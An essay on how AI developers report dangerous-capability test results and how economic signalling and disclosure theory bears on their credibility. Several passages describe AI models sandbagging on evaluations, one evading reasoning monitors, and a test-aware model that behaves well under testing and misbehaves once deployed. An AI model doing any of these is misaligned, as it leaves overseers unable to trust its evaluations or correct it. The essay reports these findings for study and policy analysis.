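# How AI Developers Can Report Dangerous-Capability Test Results Credibly

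## What a dangerous-capability report claims and why readers may doubt it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as coaching a novice to build a biological weapon or breaking into a well-protected computer. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before they release a model. They publish the results in a model report, usually titled "system card" or "model card". Governments, customers and outside researchers use these reports to judge how much risk a new model poses.

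Readers mostly have to take the developer's word. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). The developer chooses the tests, runs them, writes up the results and earns the revenue if the model is released. A company that barely searched can report that it found no dangerous capability, just as one that searched hard and found nothing can. The next section covers the economic theory of signalling, which deals with whether readers can tell two such companies apart.

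### From a test to a decision

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for writing up such tests, gives a worked example from biology. An imaginary developer worries about a small group of people with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The developer assumes that a lack of laboratory skill is what holds them back, so the test measures that skill. The model reads a short description of an experiment and answers multiple-choice questions about what went wrong. A harmless example would describe yeast that will not grow and ask which step to check first. Undergraduates in the example score 60%. If the model scores lower, the developer treats this as strong evidence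 that it cannot give expert help, because answering such questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is inconclusive and calls for more testing.

Capture the flag is a common format for cybersecurity tests. Evaluators build a practice computer with a security flaw, hide a short string of text (the flag) on it, and tell the model to retrieve it. Harder tests use flaws from real software. To test Astra, its flagship model of 2026, OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measured how often the model could turn one into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company chose flaws that had only recently become public because older ones might have been in the model's training data.

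A test score alone doesn't determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards, so developers set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say those safeguards are needed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

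No set of questions measures that directly, so people have to judge. For its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI left the judgement to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which placed both below High in every category. The judgement on Astra took longer. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, it had more evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

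### Five claims in a model report

In a model report, the developer makes five claims: which model it tested, which tests it ran, how hard its testers tried, what the model scored, and what follows from the score. Each claim can mislead readers even if every sentence in the report is true.

One reason to doubt a report is that the developer may not have tested the model it released. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may test one of these instead. OpenAI (2024) disclosed in its *o1 System Card* that it ran its refusal tests on the released o1 but its dangerous-capability tests on a "near-final" checkpoint. It judged that the results still applied because later training had only improved how well the model followed instructions and formats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He quoted a defence by Roon, a pseudonymous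 OpenAI employee, who wrote that the checkpoint followed instructions less well than the real o1 and that the danger tests are meant to certify a model as safe, not to show it off. But a model that follows instructions badly will fail tests it might otherwise pass, so a low score from the checkpoint is weaker evidence about the released model.

Safeguards also make scores harder to interpret. A model with its refusals and filters in place may score near zero on a biology test because it declines to answer, so readers learn little from the score about what the model could do for someone who gets around the refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Google had reported danger tests only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, although its cloud service let customers retrain the model on any data,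 which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Bowen and colleagues want developers to also test a version with safeguards off and report both results, because the safeguards-off score alone doesn't show whether the protections work. McCaslin and colleagues mention cases in which the safeguards-off version scored lower than the safeguarded one, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals had also damaged the model.

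A reader sees only the tests that the developer chose to publish. Scientists call the risk of unpublished results the file-drawer problem, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, includes a question about how developers deal with it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) notes that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers but published no results. It also reports that Anthropic, in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, had given up on one biology test as a way to rule out danger. Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that scores were so high that it no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. In its report on Claude 4, the company placed its models below the threshold without mentioning that earlier judgment.

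Outsiders have the most trouble checking how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's full ability. This effort, called elicitation, can involve prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. When it is poor, a model fails for trivial reasons, such as lacking a tool, giving up early or putting the answer in the wrong format. Stein-Perlman compared results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Claude Sonnet 3.6 had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, but scored 0.21 when Anthropic did. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain why. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts per task and got about 0.72.

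The number of attempts still affects newer models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a reverse-engineering test on the first try and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI figures in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model in the world'* (2026). Stein-Perlman concedes that he hand-picked his examples because the published reports contain too little information for a systematic comparison. His examples show how much a score can change, but not how often weak elicitation has hidden a dangerous capability.

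Even after a thorough test, the developer chooses how to report the score. It can give an average or a maximum, and it can leave out how many runs it made or how much the results varied. McCaslin and colleagues warn that different scoring methods can produce radically different numbers. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), Anthropic itself has cautioned that results can shift with the way a test arranges its answer options. Sometimes the developer gives no number. For one set of cyber tests, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three tests. Google DeepMind gave scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice biology tests but no human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the model did better or worse than a specialist.

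Vague wording does the most damage when a developer infers risk from test scores. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model scored close to the ceiling on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below the High threshold and, as Stein-Perlman complained, did not explain what result would have led it to decide otherwise. Meta's whole public account of its chemical, biological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1 was one sentence saying that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious users. Bowen and colleagues could not tell from it whether Meta had tested the model with or without safeguards. Meta also did not define how much uplift would count as meaningful.

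Hedged wording can also be honest. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but admitted that this was a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored within the range it associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but qualified the score because the test seemed saturated and relied on simulation. Those are sound reasons to distrust a high score, but a developer that wanted to explain away a bad result would give them too.

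Since 2025 the conclusion has often included a claim about safeguards. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recounts how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological ability and began claiming that safeguards contained it. By November 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and High both in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Once a model has reached one threshold, a claim of inability concerns the next one up. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra deserved a Critical rating in biology, but he was not confident of this.

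### Two opposite incentives

A developer has a commercial reason to understate danger. When OpenAI released o1, its rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk rating was Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a higher rating would have kept the product off the market. McCaslin and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

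Developers also have reasons to make a model look more dangerous, because the same results can attract customers, investors and governments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI cited the result in its assessment of how dangerous the model was, and days later Engadget included the same score in its account of what the new product did well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) advertises the newer model as the best in the world for scientists, and scientific skill is close to the capability that a High rating in biology and chemistry indicates. Investors may also take an alarming result as a sign that a company leads its rivals, and governments may conclude that they need its help.

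Some critics have accused developers of exaggeration. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, described scheming evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave, as "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025). In these tests, a researcher can steer the model towards a shocking outcome. Exaggerating a model's abilities is harder, because when OpenAI reports that Astra found two unknown flaws during a test, for example, the people who maintain the software can check the claim.

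Readers therefore have to ask which way the developer would want to skew each claim. A company that wanted its model to look safe would test an early checkpoint, allow one attempt per task and compare the results with those of top experts. A company that wanted its model to look powerful would test the version with the fewest restrictions, allow many attempts and use old problems whose answers the model may have memorised. OpenAI notes that its published cyber results for Astra reflect a special access programme for defenders, and that the default product is configured differently.

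Comparing the safety report with the sales material also helps. OpenAI reported in its launch post that GPT-6.2 Astra had set a record on a science test that includes interpreting real biological data. Mowshowitz noticed that the model's scores on the High-level biology danger tests in the system card had dropped slightly. The tests differ and a slight drop may be noise, but the developer should explain such a discrepancy.

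### Lying, not looking, and looking badly

A developer can give a false all-clear by lying. It may know that the model is dangerous and report otherwise, or it may rig the test, as Volkswagen did. AI developers have a new way to rig tests because a model can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that humans could instruct a model to do this on dangerous-capability tests, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026). No developer in the AI cases above has been proven to have lied.

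Other developers appear not to test for dangerous capabilities, so they can truthfully write that they have detected none. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluations in the model card for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that developers other than the handful he discussed had apparently done no dangerous-capability testing.

A developer can also test badly in good faith. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and on 22 September corrected the results of a health test that it had misconfigured. Anthropic had to correct a statement about its training data in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Neither mistake concerned a dangerous-capability test, but McCaslin and colleagues observe that people who run those tests often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. Outside evaluators can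 make such errors too, since they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

A model can also mislead honest testers by deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". Anthropic says in its risk report that a model might do this without being instructed to. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. The results of even a well-run test may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting.

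The three failures call for different remedies. Penalties for false statements may deter a developer from lying, but they don't correct an honest test in which the model stopped too early, and a legal duty to test does not make the tests good. The failures are also not always easy to tell apart. Suppose a developer suspects its elicitation is weak but doesn't improve it because a better attempt might raise the score. That developer has run the test and hasn't lied about it, but it is hardly acting in good faith.

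## When honest and dishonest reports can be told apart

Economists have studied situations where a sender knows something that a reader wants to know and would gain by misleading the reader. This work dates back to the 1970s and mostly concerns used cars, job applicants and company accounts. How far the reader can trust the sender depends on how much the sender would lose by making a false report and on whether anyone can check it.

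### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much of it a sensible reader can believe. In their model, the sender reveals a rough category rather than the exact figure, and communication improves as the interests of sender and reader become more alike.

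Suppose a model's risk lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and its developer wants readers to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. Exact figures would not be credible, because the developer would subtract 10 and readers would learn to add it back. But the developer can credibly report "low" for risks below 70 and "high" for risks above. Readers who hear "low" expect a risk of 35, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "high" expect 85. A developer at exactly 70 wants readers to believe 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 70 it does better with "low", and above 70 with "high". The boundary rises with the developer's bias, which is 10 points here. At a bias of 25 points the boundary reaches 100, so "low" covers every case and readers learn nothing.

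A developer that wants to look as safe as possible, whatever the truth, is beyond that point. Meta's one-sentence all-clear for Llama 3.1 comes close to cheap talk, because no test result would clearly have made it false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that, in a market without credible audits, responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower expense.

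### What copying must cost

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could recognise able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. He argued that a degree can signal ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get than others do.

The same reasoning gives a condition for reports on AI models. Let G be what a developer gains when readers believe that its model is safe. A signal separates honest developers from dishonest ones if sending it costs less than G for a developer whose model is safe and more than G for one whose model is dangerous, because only the honest developer then gains by sending it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) uses the same condition and derives the least costly signal that satisfies it, which costs an imitator exactly what it would gain by imitating.

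Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 100 to a developer, which can signal safety by letting skilled outsiders attack its model for a month. A developer with a safe model would lose 30 in fees and delay. A developer with a dangerous model would lose 150, because the outsiders would probably find the danger and publish it. Only the developer with the safe model would invite them. But if the outsiders get only two days and weak tools, the developer with the dangerous model may lose only 40. Both developers would then invite them, and readers couldn't use the invitation to tell which model is safe.

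A report's expense alone is therefore little evidence that it is honest. If a 300-page report costs every developer 50 to write, every developer that wants the 100 will write one. AI tools may also weaken signals that used to work. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* describes a case in which AI saves the weaker sender more than the stronger one, which makes imitation easier and can lead both to produce work of the same quality. The paper is about signalling in general, but AI also makes a thorough-looking methods section easier to produce.

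A sender can also choose when to bear the cost. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that wants to convince a rival that it would not abuse powerful AI. The state can bear the full cost at the start, spread it over time, accept a cost that it may later reduce, or make a commitment that imposes a cost only if it breaks its word. AI companies face similar choices when they make public commitments about their models.

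### Why silence can reveal the worst

Some evidence is hard to fake but easy to withhold. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a merchant who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples afterwards, so the merchant can't lie, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should expect an empty box. Even a monopolist therefore does best to give the exact number.

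The argument also works for test results. Suppose models fall into five equally likely risk levels, from 1 (safest) to 5, and readers know every developer has tested. Each developer can publish its true level or stay silent, and wants readers to think its level is as low as possible. If everyone stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 would look safer if they published. Once they did, readers would assume a higher average for those still silent, which would give more developers a reason to publish.

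| Levels still silent | Average that readers infer from silence | Who does better by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with every level revealed, because only a developer at level 5 gains nothing by publishing, and readers infer that a developer who stays silent is at level 5.

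Grossman needed strong assumptions to get this result. Buyers must be able to check a claim easily, and they must know that the seller has the information. Patients cannot check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" is too vague. A developer's claim that its model is "safe" is also too vague to check. But if the developer publishes the questions, the number of attempts and the scores, outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test.

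In Grossman's model, a seller can offer a warranty when nobody can check quality before the sale. A car maker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full coverage. Developers could in principle promise to pay for harm their models cause, but the promise is worth less when the harm would exceed everything the company owns.

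Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about full disclosure using a model of a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but not alter them. He noted that the result needs a strong assumption, in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable results, and the buyer should assume that every result left out is no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if a developer ran ten danger tests and published three, readers should assume that the other seven looked at least as bad as the worst of the three, but they can do this only if they know that ten tests were run.

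### When some developers have not tested

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not harm the business if released. If shareholders don't know whether a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing it, because a manager who knows nothing would also be silent.

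Suppose 50 of 100 developers have tested their models, with ten at each risk level from 1 to 5, and readers can't tell which developers have tested. Those at levels 1, 2 and 3 publish their results. Those at levels 4 and 5 stay silent, as do the 50 that haven't tested. The untested models average 3, so the average across all 70 silent developers is (50 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 5) ÷ 70, or about 3.4. A developer at level 4 would only hurt itself by publishing, because readers already assume its level is about 3.4. Twenty of the 70 silent developers are hiding a bad result, and readers can't identify them. With these five levels, more than five in six developers must have tested before those at level 4 do better by publishing.

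A duty to publish would not be enough to fix this. It would expose the 20 developers that were hiding results, and readers would then rate each of the remaining 50 at their average of 3. But a developer that had not yet tested would lose its reason to do so. If it tested, it would have to publish a result that would be 3 on average, and if it didn't, readers would assume 3 anyway, so any expense would deter it from testing. Under voluntary publication, a developer at least has a selfish reason to test, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. In the example, testing would give it an average reputation of about 2.6 instead of 3.4.

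A duty to test therefore matters as much as a duty to report, and readers must also be able to tell whether each developer has tested. The calculation assumes that developers care only about what readers believe, but some will test to avoid causing harm or being sued. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) modelled developers who are uncertain what harm their algorithms will do to others. They found that mandatory testing alone falls short of the best outcome for society, but that testing combined with liability for harm comes close to it when testing is cheap, even if the law limits how much a developer can lose.

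Unravelling can also stop because disclosure harms the developer. A developer that publishes its biology tests in detail may help rivals, or people who want to misuse the model. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full unravelling remains possible as long as the benefit of disclosure is at least as large as the harm, but equilibria with only partial disclosure can also exist. Suppose, with the five risk levels, that every developer has tested and that publishing is as bad for a developer as being rated 0.6 of a level riskier. If readers take silence to mean 5, a developer at level 4 publishes, because 4.6 is better than 5. If readers take silence to mean 4.5, it doesn't publish, because 4.6 is worse than 4.5. Either outcome can persist, depending on how suspicious readers are.

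Old results create a similar problem. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders whose information about a changing situation is accurate but of different ages. If certification has any cost, senders with fresh observations certify them and senders with stale ones stay silent. A developer that has updated its model several times since its last full test is comparable to a sender with stale observations.

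*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports that unravelling is often incomplete in practice too. When nutrition labelling is voluntary, makers of healthier food tend to label their products, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. Mandatory labels change what people buy. The paper predicts the same problem with AI, where suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report safety risks.

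### Checking reports and punishing false ones

AI developers can lie about their test results but may be penalized for it. This puts them between the senders in cheap-talk models, who can lie without penalty, and those in disclosure models, who cannot lie at all. Suppose a developer with a dangerous model gains 100 if it falsely reports that the model is safe and isn't caught, and loses 400 if an auditor catches it. If the chance of detection is p, the expected gain from lying is 100 × (1 − p) − 400 × p, or 100 − 500p. The developer therefore profits from lying only if p is below 20%.

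*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the general rule. If a false report gains V when it passes and loses L when it fails, and true and false reports are equally hard to write, the chance of detection must be at least V ÷ (V + L). Auditors therefore don't have to catch every false report. If the loss doubles to 800, they need to catch only about 11%.

Heavy penalties can deter honest developers from reporting when auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers whose models are safe. If such a developer gains 100 when readers accept its report and loses 400 when an auditor accuses it, it expects to gain 95 − 20, or 75, by reporting, so it still reports. With a penalty above 1,900, it would expect to lose by truthfully claiming that its model was safe. If auditors also catch 10% of liars, only a penalty between 900 and 1,900 will deter liars without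 deterring honest developers. If auditors catch liars no more often than they accuse honest developers, no penalty can do this.

Auditors' mistakes can also weaken deterrence. If auditors wrongly accuse 5% of the developers that admit danger, perhaps of hiding something worse, the average payoff from admitting danger falls by 20. Developers then do better by lying until the chance of detection reaches 24%.

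*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to a company that insures one AI model and then runs another. The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal what the company gains from the switch. If the company gains 100 and the insurer detects the switch 20% of the time, the penalty must be at least 500. This matches the earlier example, where a liar who was caught lost the 100 and a further 400. This kind of contract would also suit cases where a developer might test one checkpoint and release another.

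Regulators also have to keep auditing after the threat of audits has led developers to report truthfully. If a regulator knows that every developer is truthful because it fears an audit, the regulator has no reason to pay for one. Once audits stop, developers can again gain by lying. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) concludes that the government must commit in advance to checking a fixed share of reports, whatever they contain.

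Concentrating audits on alarming reports would reward developers for reporting no danger. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses this problem in a different setting, where language models list the factors behind their answers and an auditor checks a few. If the auditor mostly checks factors that the model rates as important, a model that rates none as important avoids those checks entirely. Giving every factor a minimum chance of being audited fixes the rule, but adding a bonus for each factor reported does not, because the model can then gain by naming factors that played no part. By the same logic, a government that rewarded developers for every danger they reported would encourage exaggeration.

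*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lets the auditor set a separate probability of checking each kind of report. An auditor of dangerous-capability tests could then check more often when a developer reports that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, since developers gain the most from lying in those reports.

### What to believe after a "safe" report

Readers also want to know how likely a model is to be dangerous once its developer has reported that it is safe. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 300 are dangerous. Developers report all 700 safe models as safe, along with 240 (80%) of the dangerous ones. Of the 940 models reported safe, 240 (26%) are dangerous. A reader would have put the risk at 30% before reading the report, so the reader has learned very little from it. If developers reported only 10% of the dangerous models as safe, 30 of the 730 models reported safe would be dangerous,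 and the risk would fall to 4%.

The 80% can include lies, tests that nobody ran and tests in which the model stopped too early. The reader's calculation is the same whatever the cause.

The risk that remains after a model passes a test also depends on the starting risk. If only 5% of models were dangerous, even the weak test, which misses 80% of dangerous models, would leave a risk of 4%. If 60% were dangerous, the strong test, which misses 10%, would leave a risk of 13%. As their models become more capable, developers therefore need stronger tests to justify the same confidence.

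Wrongful accusations hardly change these figures, but they matter a great deal to anyone reading an accusation. If auditors wrongly flag 5% of the safe models, they make 35 wrongful accusations. When they miss 80% of the dangerous models, they correctly flag only 60, so more than a third of the accused developers have safe models. When they miss 10%, they correctly flag 270, and about one accusation in nine is wrong.

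### Models of AI companies' own choices

Several recent papers adapt this theory to AI companies, though few deal directly with danger reports. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) starts from Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument and asks whether AI companies would help users check what their products tell them. It concludes that in a market full of similar products, companies can increase use of a product through cues that make it seem trustworthy, including flattery. Unravelling requires readers who punish silence, and companies have little reason to disclose to users who don't check.

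*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which outsiders can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. Until then, they may not know the company has an AI model to report on, so they can't treat its silence as a bad sign.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines the problem of exaggerated warnings between two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect that its rival has exaggerated the danger to slow it down. Because both fear losing their place in the race, they then demand very strong evidence before they act, and even a compelling warning can fail to produce joint action. A laboratory that shares only its most alarming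 evidence makes this worse, because it gives its rival a reason to doubt all of it. The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats the AI as the strategic party. An evaluator tests one copy of a model and then decides whether to deploy a second. In a well-designed test, the model can't tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed. Suppose that a misaligned model scores 1 if it misbehaves after deployment and 0 otherwise, and that the evaluator deploys only a model that behaved well in the test. A model that recognises the test behaves well there, misbehaves later and always scores 1. A model that can't recognise it must misbehave with the same probability, x, in both places, so it passes the test and then misbehaves with probability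 x × (1 − x). This probability is highest, at one in four, when the model misbehaves half the time. When a misaligned model does pass, even an honest developer could publish a false all-clear, and no penalty for lying would prevent it.

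## The case for detailed public reporting

Supporters of detailed reporting want developers to publish enough about their dangerous-capability tests for outsiders to judge the tests. A virologist could then notice if the questions were too easy, and a programmer could notice if the model lacked an obvious tool. Other researchers could repeat any test that uses public questions and a released model.

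Detailed reports also make omissions more informative. As in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, readers can assume the worst about an omission only if they know what the developer could have reported. A public checklist gives them that knowledge. Once several developers state how many attempts a model had at each question, readers can suspect that a developer who omits the number allowed only one attempt.

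Detailed reporting also makes lying riskier. In the earlier example of a false all-clear, the developer stood to gain from lying only when the chance of detection was below 20%. Suppose outsiders have a 2% chance of exposing any one false figure. A developer could publish one with little risk. But if it had to invent 20 figures, and the chances were independent, outsiders would expose at least one about a third of the time, and the developer would no longer stand to gain from lying.

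### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to sets of questions or tasks about chemistry and biology, but doesn't yet cover trials with human volunteers or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A grader checks each test in a model report against 28 criteria, giving one point if the developer provided all or most of the information, half a point for a defined minimum and nothing for less. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open to independent scrutiny only if it earns the full point on every criterion.

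In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had co-written STREAM, graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and all three came out before STREAM. The table lists a gap the graders found for each of the six groups of criteria.

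| Group | What the developer should state | Gap in the 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker and ability in question, the scores that would rule danger in or out, a sample question | No developer gave a sample question |
| Test construction | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, how graders worked | OpenAI used an easier format for a virology test and did not explain the effect |
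| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, limits on time and computing | No developer gave full details |
| Performance | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | OpenAI and Anthropic gave no margin of error for the virology test |
| Baseline | Human scores, who the people were and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison | Google DeepMind gave no human scores |
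| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, time for review, disagreements among staff | No developer named concrete results that would have changed its conclusion |

Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least partly by at least one developer, but individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented Gemini tests met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria even partly, and the best-documented tests for o3 and Opus 4 met 11 of 20 and 11 of 23, respectively. Developers could have closed much of the gap by adopting each other's reporting practices. On the virology test, for example, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error.

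Some of the missing details changed what the results meant. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the company's chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, so that comparison favors Gemini.

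On the same virology test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that built the test, later recommended a format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had not hidden anything, and because it had named the format it used, outsiders could see why the two sets of scores differed.

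To discourage selective reporting, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish results under different test conditions, or to state that they ran no such variations. In one of their examples, an imaginary model averages 47.3% with standard settings and 63.7% with extra supporting software, looser limits on time and length, and the best of five answers. In another, human experts average 62%. If all three scores came from the same test, the developer could choose settings that put its model below or above the experts. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to register in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body, which results would raise a model's risk rating.

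These rules work less well when a developer leaves out a whole test. Graders score only the tests that appear in a report, so leaving one out doesn't lower the score on the criteria for individual tests. STREAM asks developers to describe other important evidence, but a reader who doesn't know a test took place can't tell that it is missing.

Because some details would help an attacker, developers may black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and give other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them. The criterion counts as met if that body confirms in the report that it has checked the material. Reed and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for elicitation methods that a company wants to keep from competitors. Since developers can have innocent reasons for leaving out their methods, readers can't safely treat every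 gap as a sign of danger.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer can earn full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues intended this, because a good description lets experts see that the test is bad. That helps only if experts read the report and someone acts on their objections.

### Results with and without safeguards

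Bowen and colleagues, who want developers to report results both with and without safeguards, describe what each combination would mean:

- If the model lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests, the developer can probably release it safely, even by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- If it lacks the abilities but complies with the requests, it may be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable successor.
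- If it has the abilities but refuses, the developer may be able to offer it as an online service, but should not publish the weights.
- If it has the abilities and complies, the developer should not release it in any form until the safeguards are stronger.

If a developer publishes only one of the two results, readers can't tell some of these cases apart. When Bowen and colleagues compared companies in early 2025, they found that OpenAI had come closest to full reporting. For o1, it had published scores with and without safeguards and described its methods. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but hadn't stated how often that version refused. It had reported whether the models crossed its thresholds, but gave no results with safeguards on. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta described some of its cyber tests on Llama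 3.1 as running "without guardrails", yet the model still refused some requests. Outside evaluators couldn't fill these gaps, because they mostly tested safeguarded versions too.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards either, so they estimated the models' ability indirectly. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were related to weapons but mild enough that models almost never refused them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

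| Model | Approximate score on chemistry questions | Approximate share of unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

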